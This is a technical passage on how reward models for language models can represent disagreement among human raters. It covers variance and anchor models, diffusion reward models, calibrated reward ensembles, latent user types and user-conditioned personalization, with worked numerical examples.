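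An AUROC of 0.648 is better than chance but far from reliable, since an uncontested pair looks more contested than a contested one about 35% of the time. The better results also relied on more information than which reply won. The best detector learned from separate ratings of each reply, and the new mean-and-variance model learned from ties and strengths of preference, which the older loss ignores.

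Even so, the predictions could help find prompts that divide people. Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to replies from five language models in WildBench, a test set of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused. Another 8 could reasonably be read in more than one way.

### What comparisons leave open

If we multiply every mean and standard deviation by 10, the top and bottom of the fraction in the mean-and-variance formula also grow tenfold, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. Adding a constant to every mean changes neither. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the means and variances, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves.

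A common factor doesn't change how replies to one prompt rank, even by a low quantile, because it multiplies every quantile by the same amount. But it does change which replies a developer flags for having a standard deviation above 1, and it can distort a comparison of the spreads from two models.

The problem is worse if people compare only replies to the same prompt, as in HH-RLHF, because the factor and the constant can then differ from prompt to prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would increase the variance of the means and push $r^2$ toward 1 without changing any predictions. So the value of $r^2$ depends partly on details of training. Those details are less likely to explain the drop on mixed labels, because Siththaranjan and colleagues used nearly the same training setup for all three datasets.

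Fang and colleagues' solution is to add anchor labels, which place individual replies on a fixed scale. They choose two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and label each reply by whether it clears neither, only the lower one, or both (roughly bad, normal and good). Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of clearing each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

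$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a reply whose score exceeds the lower one with probability 0.7 and the upper one with probability 0.2 has a mean of about 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.73. If the upper probability were 0.5, the mean would be 1 and the standard deviation about 1.9. The training objective adds the loss on these labels to the loss on comparisons, and the comparison data retain the share of raters who chose each reply.

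In simulations where the true means and spreads were known, the anchored model recovered both. Fang and colleagues then trained models on four real datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy with a single score, 73.2% with an unanchored spread and 80.4% with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On another test, PPE-P, the single-score model did slightly better than the anchored one (59.3% against 58.2%).

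These scores measure how well a model picks the better reply, not how well it represents disagreement. The anchors also came from strong AI judges or an existing reward model, so part of the gain may come from their knowledge. More importantly, each judge gave a reply a single label. A model trained on those labels can learn how predictable the judge's verdict is from the text, but not how many people would call the reply good. Developers would need anchor labels from many different raters to train a model to estimate that.

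### Several camps as several peaks

Even with the scale fixed, a normal curve can have the wrong shape. A curve with the true mean and variance of the ten users' values for the long reply peaks at 1.2, a value that none of them holds. The categorical version can put its probability on two separate scores. The categorical model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses whole-number ratings and labels of good, normal and bad to move each reply's probability to the right part of the scale. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) also favors predicting the full distribution, because a model trained to predict only the variance can end up fitting noise.

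Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid fixing a shape or a list of scores in advance. They borrow diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, they take a real rating $r_0$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the rating gradually disappears. A small network learns to predict the noise from $r_t$, $t$ and a language model's internal representation of the prompt and reply. To score a new reply, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one possible score. Wang and colleagues repeat this 32 times. If raters of similar replies were split between 1 and 4, some runs should end near 1 and others near 4, so the two camps show up as two peaks.

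They compared the diffusion model's predicted distributions with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, numbered here from 0 to 4. One measure was Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For helpfulness, the model's distributions were 0.80 rating points from the human ones. The distance was 1.03 both for predicting a single score and for giving every reply the dataset's overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the diffusion model again had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the overall distribution was slightly closer on two other measures.

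The number of peaks also followed human disagreement. The model's helpfulness scores fell into separate groups for 37.6% of replies whose ratings were all within one point of each other. That figure rose to 55.5% when ratings differed by two points or more, and to 63.2% when a reply had both low and high ratings. The trend is clear, but the first figure means that more than a third of replies that raters nearly agreed on still got several peaks. (With only three to five raters per reply, some real camps may also be missing from the human ratings.)

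Diffusion cannot recover strength of preference from comparisons either. For datasets without ratings, Wang and colleagues give the winner of each comparison a target score of 0.5 and the loser −0.5. In the running example, the short reply's target would be 0.5 in six records and −0.5 in four, and the long reply's would be the reverse. The model could learn two peaks of the right sizes for each reply, but the researchers would have chosen the distance between them.

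The diffusion model trained on ratings averaged 66.2 across several tests of picking the better reply, compared with 62.3 for a model that used the same data but predicted one score per attribute. A single-score model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 76.9, so predicting a spread of scores cannot replace more and better data.

### Disagreement and ignorance

A spread of scores can mean that people differ or that the model doesn't know enough. Researchers call the model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and they call the variation that would remain even with unlimited data aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a gambler choosing among roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. Watching more spins would help the gambler learn the odds, but the next spin would still be random. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend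 their spreads to capture variation caused by hidden context, which would remain even with more data of the same kind.

Developers usually measure a reward model's ignorance by training several copies from different random starting points and checking how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods, found that the model's size and the pretrained model it started from mattered most. Every copy tries to learn the same score, so the copies are not a reward ensemble in the sense of a set of different points of view.

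Suppose we train the copies on a million choices that split 60/40 between the short and long replies. Every copy will learn a score gap close to 0.41. Their near-perfect agreement shows that the model has learned the split, although four people in ten still prefer the other reply. If the copies then score a poem in a language that was missing from their training data, their scores may vary widely even if every reader of that language would love the poem.

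More ratings would make the model's prediction for the poem less uncertain. For the long reply, they would only confirm that raters are split, and the developer would have to personalize, ask the user or choose a rule for combining preferences. A low quantile penalizes both replies in the same way, even though they need different remedies.

Much of the recent work doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the width of its distributions as a sign of the model's confidence, but also lists as an advantage that they can represent disagreement between raters. *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model for images, states explicitly that its distribution over scores represents the model's own uncertainty, not the distribution of raters' answers. The diffusion model's spreads clearly reflect some ignorance on the model's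 part. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of mathematics problems on which the model was least certain, its accuracy at picking a correct solution rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. The problems have right answers, so differences in taste can't explain the improvement.

Separating ignorance from disagreement requires several people's judgments of the same item. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ignorance by the spread across several networks, and disagreement by the spread across several annotations. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that a classifier's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty correlated at 0.74 to 0.79 with disagreement between annotators, but only on data that recorded such disagreement. Even a good estimate of this kind combines lasting differences between people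 with each person's own inconsistency, and the two can be separated only by asking the same people the same question more than once. *Epistemic Deep Learning* cites doubts about whether ignorance and randomness can be cleanly separated in large models.

### Who likes what

Even a model that has learned the true spread of scores for both replies in the running example can mispredict the vote. The losses of Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the two scores independently, as though different people had judged the short reply and the long one.

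| Value of short | Value of long | Share if independent | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 24% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 24% | 0% |
| 0 | 3 | 16% | 40% |

Only the 36% in the top row clearly prefer the short reply. Adding half of the 24% who value both replies at 0 gives 48%, so the model predicts a narrow majority for the long reply, even though 60% of the users prefer the short one. Almost half of the imagined population likes both replies or neither, but no actual users do.

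Training would correct the predicted vote, but it could do so by distorting the spreads. For example, a categorical model could score the short reply at 0.5 for everyone and the long reply at 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. These scores reproduce the 60/40 split exactly but imply that Ida and Tom like the short reply equally.

Assuming independence also causes errors when two replies are similar. Suppose every user values a padded copy of the long reply at 0.1 less than the original. All ten users prefer the original, but independent draws give it only 76% of the vote, because they can pair a score from someone who likes long replies with a score from someone who doesn't. Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming during training that the scores of two replies are positively correlated when many raters call the pair a tie. This helps with near-copies but not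 in the case of Ida and Tom, where the scores are negatively correlated because anyone who values one reply highly gives the other a 0.

Even if a model predicts every vote correctly, separate spreads don't show whether the same people like both of two replies, which the assistant may need to know. Suppose two replies are each worth 1 to five of the ten users and 0 to the other five. If the same five people like both replies, the other five get nothing they value from either. If each reply appeals to a different five, an assistant that matches replies to users can satisfy all ten. The spreads are identical in the two cases. To distinguish them, a model has to link Tom's 3 for the long reply to his 0 for the short one. A reward ensemble can do this because each of its functions scores every reply from one point of view.

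## Learning a set of reward functions that matches the split

In the running example, one reward function with a weight of 0.6 can represent the users who prefer the short reply, and another with a weight of 0.4 can represent those who prefer the long one. Halpern and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) propose learning such sets from soft labels, without rater identities. They object to sorting raters into groups first, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and the same person's preferences can change with context.

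### Pairwise calibration

Write $p^*(x,A,B)$ for the share of people who prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$. An ensemble with functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ predicts the share

$$\hat p(x,A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big],$$

which is the total weight of the functions that rank $A$ above $B$. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

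$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of replies from the starting model.

For the ten users, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predict the split exactly, so the error is zero. Equal weights predict 50%, for an error of 0.01. A single function that ranks the short reply higher predicts 100%, for an error of 0.16.

Calibration here depends only on how each function orders the replies, not on how strongly anyone prefers one, so calibrated rewards don't guarantee calibrated policies. Suppose we train one policy on each function, using the users' own scores, $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that writes both replies equally often. The first policy gives the short reply 73% of the time and the second 5%. Choosing between the policies with probabilities equal to their weights then yields the short reply 46% of the time, not 60%. This figure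 approaches 60% as $\beta$ shrinks. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this gap and define calibration by order partly because it is easier to analyze.

### How many functions are enough

One reward function per person would match every share, but the ensemble would be as large as the population. For a single prompt with $m$ replies, $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ functions are always enough, which is 46 for ten replies. Finding such a set is NP-hard even for a developer who knows every share exactly, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

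Some tables of shares cannot come from any set of consistent rankings. For example, 70% of people cannot prefer $A$ to $B$ while 70% prefer $B$ to $C$ and 70% prefer $C$ to $A$. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, not 210%. With many replies, there are far more restrictions of this kind. Halpern and colleagues prove that an efficient way to find calibrated ensembles would also provide an efficient test of whether a table is possible. That test would efficiently solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backward.

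Allowing a small error makes the task much more manageable. Halpern and colleagues prove that $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions, rounded up, are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$, and the proof works like an opinion poll. Draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On any pair, the expected squared error of the sample's share is

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

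At least one possible sample must have an error no greater than the average, so some set of $k$ functions has an error of at most $1/(4k)$. For a typical error of 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), 25 functions are enough, however many people or prompts there are. Developers can't use the proof to find these functions, because they can't observe anyone's complete reward function.

Halpern and colleagues also have an ethical reason to keep ensembles small, which is their concern about the effects of extreme personalization.

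### Removing extreme functions

A calibrated ensemble could still contain a function that most people would reject. To identify such functions, Halpern and colleagues use a disagreement score $\Phi$, the chance that a function and a randomly chosen person rank a random pair of replies differently. They call a function an outlier if

$$\Phi > c\,\Phi_{\min} + (c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score any function can achieve and $c \ge 2$ is a cutoff that the developer chooses.

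They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(c-1)$ of the weight. This is because most of an ensemble's weight must lie fairly close to its average prediction, which is close to the population's shares if the ensemble is calibrated. Removing functions with a total weight of $w$ changes each predicted share by at most $w$, so the typical error after pruning is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(c-1)$. For example, suppose the best function disagrees with people 5% of the time, the ensemble's typical error is 1 percentage point, and $c = 11$. Outliers are then functions that disagree with people more than 67% of the time. They hold at most 10% of the weight, and removing them raises the typical error to at most 11 points.

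This guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. In MultiPref, the majority on each pair averages 63% of raters, so $\Phi_{\min}$ is at least 0.37. With any $c$ above 2.7, a function would have to disagree with people more than 100% of the time to count as an outlier, which is impossible. With a smaller $c$, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half the weight. In the running example, the function that ranks the long reply higher disagrees with 60% of users, below the minimum threshold of 80%, so pruning would not remove the minority's view. But the disagreement score only measures how unpopular a function is, so a function that reflects the harmless tastes of a few people could score high, and a dangerous one could score low if most people share its preferences.

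### Training one function at a time

Fitting all the functions and weights together would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the soft labels by minimizing the squared difference between each share and $\sigma(r_1(x,A) - r_1(x,B))$.
2. For each pair, calculate the residual $e = p - \hat p$, where $p$ is the share of raters who chose $A$ and $\hat p$ is the current ensemble's prediction.
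3. Train another reward model, from the same starting language model, to minimize the average of $\big(e - \sigma(r_j(x,A) - r_j(x,B))\big)^2$.
4. Keep the trained functions fixed and refit all the weights to minimize the squared error on the training data. Then return to step 2, and stop when the error on separate validation data no longer falls.

In the running example, suppose the first reward function ranks the short reply higher. The ensemble then predicts 100% for the short reply when the true share is 60%, leaving a residual of −0.4. The logistic function is never negative, so the closest fit comes from a second reward function that ranks the long reply far above the short one. Refitting the weights gives 0.6 for the first reward function and 0.4 for the second.

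If the ensemble already predicts a pair perfectly, the residual is 0, and the loss in step 3 pushes the new function to rank the second reply firmly above the first, regardless of which reply is listed second. Training on each pair in both orders would remove this effect, because the best fit would then be a tie.

### Tests on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight functions from Llama-3-8B on four datasets that record several judgments of each pair.

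| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 on average | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 3,217 | 7.6 on average | 84% |

The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, not from people, so the test on that dataset shows only that the method can reproduce disagreement between models.

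With so few judgments per pair, even a perfect ensemble would appear to make errors. If a population splits 60/40 and four people vote, chance alone adds an average of 0.06 to the squared error. This amount is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one is best.

The researchers compared their ensembles with the best possible single deterministic model, which predicts that everyone will choose the majority's reply. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower squared error than this model on all four datasets. Adding functions beyond about six brought little improvement.

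The comparison favors the single model in one respect, since it always knows which reply the majority chose, even on the held-out prompts. But it can only predict 0% or 100%, which is costly when people are divided. If a share $p$ of raters chose the majority's reply, its squared error is $(1-p)^2$. A model that ignores the text and always predicts 50% has an error of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The difference is

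$$(1-p)^2 - \big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2 = \tfrac34 - p,$$

so always predicting 50% beats the best deterministic model whenever the average majority is below 75%. That is true of MultiPref and, narrowly, of HelpSteer2. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would predict 50% on every pair, so an ensemble could beat the baseline on these datasets without learning anything about the replies. The baseline is harder to beat on PersonalLLM and especially on Reddit TL;DR, so the results there are better evidence that the method works.

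A more informative comparison would use a single Bradley-Terry score trained on the same soft labels. In the running example, its score gap of 0.41 predicts a 60% share, with no error. Halpern and colleagues note that under the Bradley-Terry model the size of the score gap can be inferred from the share of votes, but they did not test their ensembles against such a model.

An ensemble can match some patterns that a single score cannot. The earlier example with a padded copy of the long reply contains one.

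| Comparison | True share | One Bradley-Terry score | Two functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over long | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Short over padded | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Long over padded | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit all three shares, because the first two require the long and padded replies to have equal scores and the third requires a huge gap between them. An ensemble also links a person's likely opinions of different replies, and it gives the developer a separate function for training each policy. The experiments don't show how often real data contains patterns like this, or how much accuracy an ensemble would gain from them.

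To check whether the functions differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between pairs of functions ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR. The functions therefore differ, but low agreement could come from poor training as well as from distinct points of view. The researchers also published some of the functions' top-ranked replies to hand-picked prompts. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown ranked cautious answers highest, and these differed mainly in length and emphasis. For a prompt asking which sport is the most difficult to play, the first and fifth functions ranked the same answer highest.

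### What pairwise shares leave open

Even if a reward model is perfectly calibrated on every pair, we can't tell from its predictions which replies people like best. For example, two populations might each compare a short reply $A$, a medium reply $B$ and a long reply $C$.

| Population | $A$ over $B$ | $B$ over $C$ | $A$ over $C$ | Favorites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank $A, B, C$; half rank $C, B, A$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | $A$ and $C$ |
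| Half rank $B, A, C$; half rank $C, A, B$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | $B$ and $C$ |

Nobody in the first population likes the medium reply best, but half the people in the second do. An ensemble that matches either population is perfectly calibrated for both. If the users are like the first population but training produces an ensemble that matches the second, no function in it ranks the short reply first, even though half the users like that reply best.

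Pairwise shares do limit what the favorites can be. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that anyone whose favorite is $y$ prefers $y$ to every other reply. The share of people whose favorite is $y$ therefore cannot exceed

$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

In the padded-copy example, the limits are 60% for the short reply, 40% for the long one and 0% for the padded one. They add up to 100%, so they must be the exact shares. For $A$, $B$ and $C$ above, each limit is 50%, so many different sets of shares are possible. The limits can be loose when there are many options. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, they averaged about 19%, although the true shares must average 5%. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with $M$ replies, no method based only on pairwise shares can guarantee every reply a probability greater than $2/M$ times its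 share of favorites.

Matching the split also doesn't determine which rankings on different prompts belong to the same function. If two functions have equal weights, we can swap their rankings on any one prompt without changing the predicted shares. One function could then rank short replies higher for recipes and long ones higher for legal questions, even if every real user prefers the same length for both. Training may favor functions that behave consistently across prompts, but calibration doesn't require it.

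For these reasons, the functions in a calibrated ensemble do not represent real groups. They may not even correspond to lasting opinions, since a population of identical people whose answers vary can produce the same 60/40 split. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the true mix of preferences, and aim only to find an ensemble that fits the shares.

### Finding user types with rater identities

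Recording which choices came from the same person can rule out some of these possibilities. In the first population above, everyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ also prefers $B$ to $C$. In the second, everyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ prefers $C$ to $B$. Asking each person about both pairs would distinguish the two populations, and an anonymous ID would be enough to link each person's answers.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use such records to sort raters into a fixed number of types, $K$, and train a policy for each. Their method, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with unobserved categories. It alternates between estimating each rater's type and retraining the policies. If $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$, and $P_k$ is the probability that its policy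 implies for a choice, the chance that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)}.$$

Suppose two types are equally common, and their policies imply an 80% and a 20% chance of choosing a long reply over a short one. If Tom chooses the long reply once, he has an 80% chance of belonging to the first type, which rises to 98% after three such choices. Next, the method sets each $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all raters and retrains every policy with DPO, weighting each rater's choices by $\gamma_{ik}$. It repeats both steps several times.

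Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on 1,500 simulated users, who each answered 32 opinion-poll questions according to the distribution of answers in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. For each country, they reported the results of whichever learned policy suited it best. Compared with a single DPO policy, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but fell by 1.7 points for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. The margin between chosen and rejected answers widened for all four countries. These gains are modest, and they come from a simulation in which users really did belong to distinct types.

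Without identities, developers can get similar information by asking people to choose a favorite from three replies instead of two. Chidambaram and colleagues consider two equally common types of people with exactly opposite scores. On every pair, one type chooses $A$ with probability $\sigma(d)$ and the other with probability $\sigma(-d)$, which average 50%, just as if everyone were indifferent. But suppose one type values three replies at 2, 0 and −2 and the other values them at −2, 0 and 2. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options, people would choose the replies about 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, while indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

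More generally, they apply a result from economics to show that one such choice per person can identify the full distribution of tastes. The result assumes an unlimited number of people and scores that are weighted sums of known features. The features must vary enough, and people's tastes must be unrelated to which replies they see.

A second simulation had three personalities, two of them opposites, and only one choice per user, so knowing who made each choice could not help. For the two opposites, EM-DPO reached 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy with two-way choices and 58.4% for both with three-way choices. Policies trained with the true types and more data reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices helped, but the method recovered only part of what it could in theory.

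Learning types this way still assumes that people fall into $K$ groups. Chidambaram and colleagues chose $K = 4$ by testing several values on validation data, even though the second simulation had only three personalities. They also acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously and that the results depend on the initial grouping. Their alternative is to estimate separate feature weights for each person, but this requires at least as many varied comparisons per person as there are weights. Methods that use what people have in common, for example by describing each person as a blend of a few prototype reward functions, need fewer comparisons per person.

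## Scoring replies for each user

A developer could train one reward model on Ida's choices and another on Tom's, but few people compare enough replies to train a whole model. User-conditioned reward models avoid this problem by learning most of their parameters once, from everyone's choices. The part that differs between users is only a few weights, a short vector or a paragraph of text.

### Shared features and personal weights

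Barreto and colleagues describe each reply by $d$ numbers, called reward features, and each user by $d$ weights. The score is the weighted sum

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{u,i}\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The running example needs only one feature. If it equals 0 for the short reply and 1 for the long one, a weight of −1 gives Ida's gap between the replies and a weight of 3 gives Tom's.

To learn the features without naming them in advance, the researchers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs $d$ numbers, then train it together with every rater's weights on comparisons labelled with anonymous rater IDs. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression.

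Suppose training has produced two features, which turn out to measure detail and warmth, and an eleventh user, Mia, compares eight pairs of replies. In five pairs, one reply scores 1 higher on detail and the two are equally warm. Mia picks the more detailed reply in four of them. In the other three pairs, one reply scores 1 higher on warmth and the two are equally detailed. She picks the warmer reply once. The best fit matches these rates:

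$$\sigma(w_{\text{detail}}) = \tfrac45 \;\Rightarrow\; w_{\text{detail}} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad \sigma(w_{\text{warmth}}) = \tfrac13 \;\Rightarrow\; w_{\text{warmth}} = \ln \tfrac12 \approx -0.69.$$

If Mia now sees a reply that scores 1 higher than its rival on both features, the gap is 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69, so the model predicts that she will choose it 67% of the time. (Real pairs usually differ on several features at once, so the developer has to fit all the weights together.)

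If Mia had picked the more detailed reply all five times, no finite weight would fit best, because a larger one would always make her choices more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of $w^2/2$, her weight for detail would be 1.18, and the model would predict that she picks the more detailed reply 76% of the time.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from the users' choices. Given ten choices from each of 500 users who were absent from training, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of a reward model trained without rater IDs did not improve that model, so the features need to be learned from data that distinguishes between raters. Two language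 models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt.

These simulated users suit the method because their tastes are weighted sums of features. A test less favorable to the method used 8 or 10 existing reward models as the users, leaving each out of training in turn. With 50 choices from the left-out model, the feature model matched or beat a single score in most cases.

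Developers can also add their own features, such as safety or factual accuracy. If they gave those features the same weight for every user, the model would have the form $c(x,y) + p(x,y,u)$, where $c$ scores what is correct and $p$ scores what pleases the user.

### A hidden vector inferred from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the encoder, to do the work of fitting. The encoder reads a user's past choices $D_u$ and returns a normal distribution over a vector $z$. The reward network then scores replies given $z$. Training minimizes

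$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on comparisons. The second pulls every user's distribution toward the same standard distribution, so the encoder departs from it only when this improves the predictions. Training requires several choices from each rater and a record of which choices came from the same person, but no other personal information.

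In one test, four types of simulated user each ranked replies by either helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. The encoder received between two and eight choices. The method correctly predicted 61.5% of choices, compared with 53.5% for a single score. With only two types of user, the figures were 74.8% and 49.8%. The single score performed close to chance because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed.

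The method has a problem with scale, because a consistent user's choices barely constrain the size of that user's scores. Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors produced rewards on very different scales, which interferes with training one policy for all users. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the reply to the others in the data:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

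This puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, and it improved the policies trained for simulated robots. But it is a Borda count for one user, so it shrinks differences in how strongly people prefer one reply to another. If the ten users choose noisily according to their true scores, Ida's replies get 0.73 and 0.27, and Tom's get 0.05 and 0.95. Tom's gap is about twice Ida's instead of three times, and with perfectly reliable choices the two gaps would be equal. This doesn't change which reply is best for Tom, but it matters if the developer later averages scores across people.

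Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a more basic failure called posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user the same distribution and the reward network learns to ignore $z$. This can keep the loss low because the reward network can predict many choices from the prompt and replies alone, a few noisy choices reveal little about the user, and the penalty falls to zero when every user has the standard distribution. With the four simulated types, the method collapsed at every penalty strength they tried. Its accuracy was 57.1%, no better than the 57.4% from a single score.

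Their repair came from an experiment in which they reversed every choice in a user's record. Tom's reversed record would belong to someone who always picks the short reply. When the encoder was working, the reversed record produced a mean vector with the opposite sign and about the same variance. When it had collapsed, both records produced the same output. Kim and Kim therefore added a term to the loss:

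$$\tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, and $\eta$ balances the two parts. The term is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. They also allowed distributions that aren't bell-shaped and let the network adjust how strongly $z$ affects each score.

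With these changes, the encoder no longer collapsed, and accuracy rose to 62.2% for four types of user. For two types it rose only from 62.7% to 63.7%. The single-score model reached about 62% in Kim and Kim's two-type test and about 50% in the original one, so accuracies from the two papers can't be compared directly.

### Placing users among prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of $K$ prototypes. In one version, the prototypes are points $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and a user's ideal reply lies somewhere between them:

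$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, p_k, \qquad r(x,y,u) = -\big\|f(x,y) - f(a_u)\big\|^2.$$

The weights are never negative and add up to one. All users share the function $f$, which maps replies into a space where similar ones are close together. A reply scores higher the closer it is to the user's ideal in that space. A second version blends $K$ functions of the prompt instead of $K$ points. In both versions, a new user needs only $K$ weights. Chen and colleagues prove for a linear version that, with enough training users, the number of choices needed from each person grows with $K$, not with the much larger number of dimensions that represent the text.

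An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of some quality. Suppose only length matters and the two prototypes are replies of 50 and 350 words. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has an ideal length of 140 words and likes replies less the further they are from it. A single weight on a length feature can't express this, because it makes longer replies either always better or always worse. But no blend of these prototypes can represent someone who wants 600 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for new users who fall outside the range of the prototypes.

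They tested it on the Reddit summaries, where a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones, much like the running example with the majority reversed. With ten choices from each new user, the method was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a policy trained with ordinary DPO. This is a very easy form of personalization, since there are only two kinds of user and one visible property of the text, its length, decides every choice.

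### Uncertainty about the user

Three choices from Tom are weaker evidence than thirty, but a fitted list of weights looks the same in both cases. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user by a distribution and carry its uncertainty through to the score. An encoder turns each past choice into an estimate of the user's position, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The method then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones:

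$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The model also has $K$ shared reward functions, each with its own distribution in the same space. The closer a function's distribution is to the user's, the more weight it gets in that user's score. For any pair of replies, the weighted functions give an average gap $\mu_\Delta$ and a variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$ around it. The predicted probability is

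$$P(A \succ B \mid u) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right),$$

which moves toward 50% when the functions disagree.

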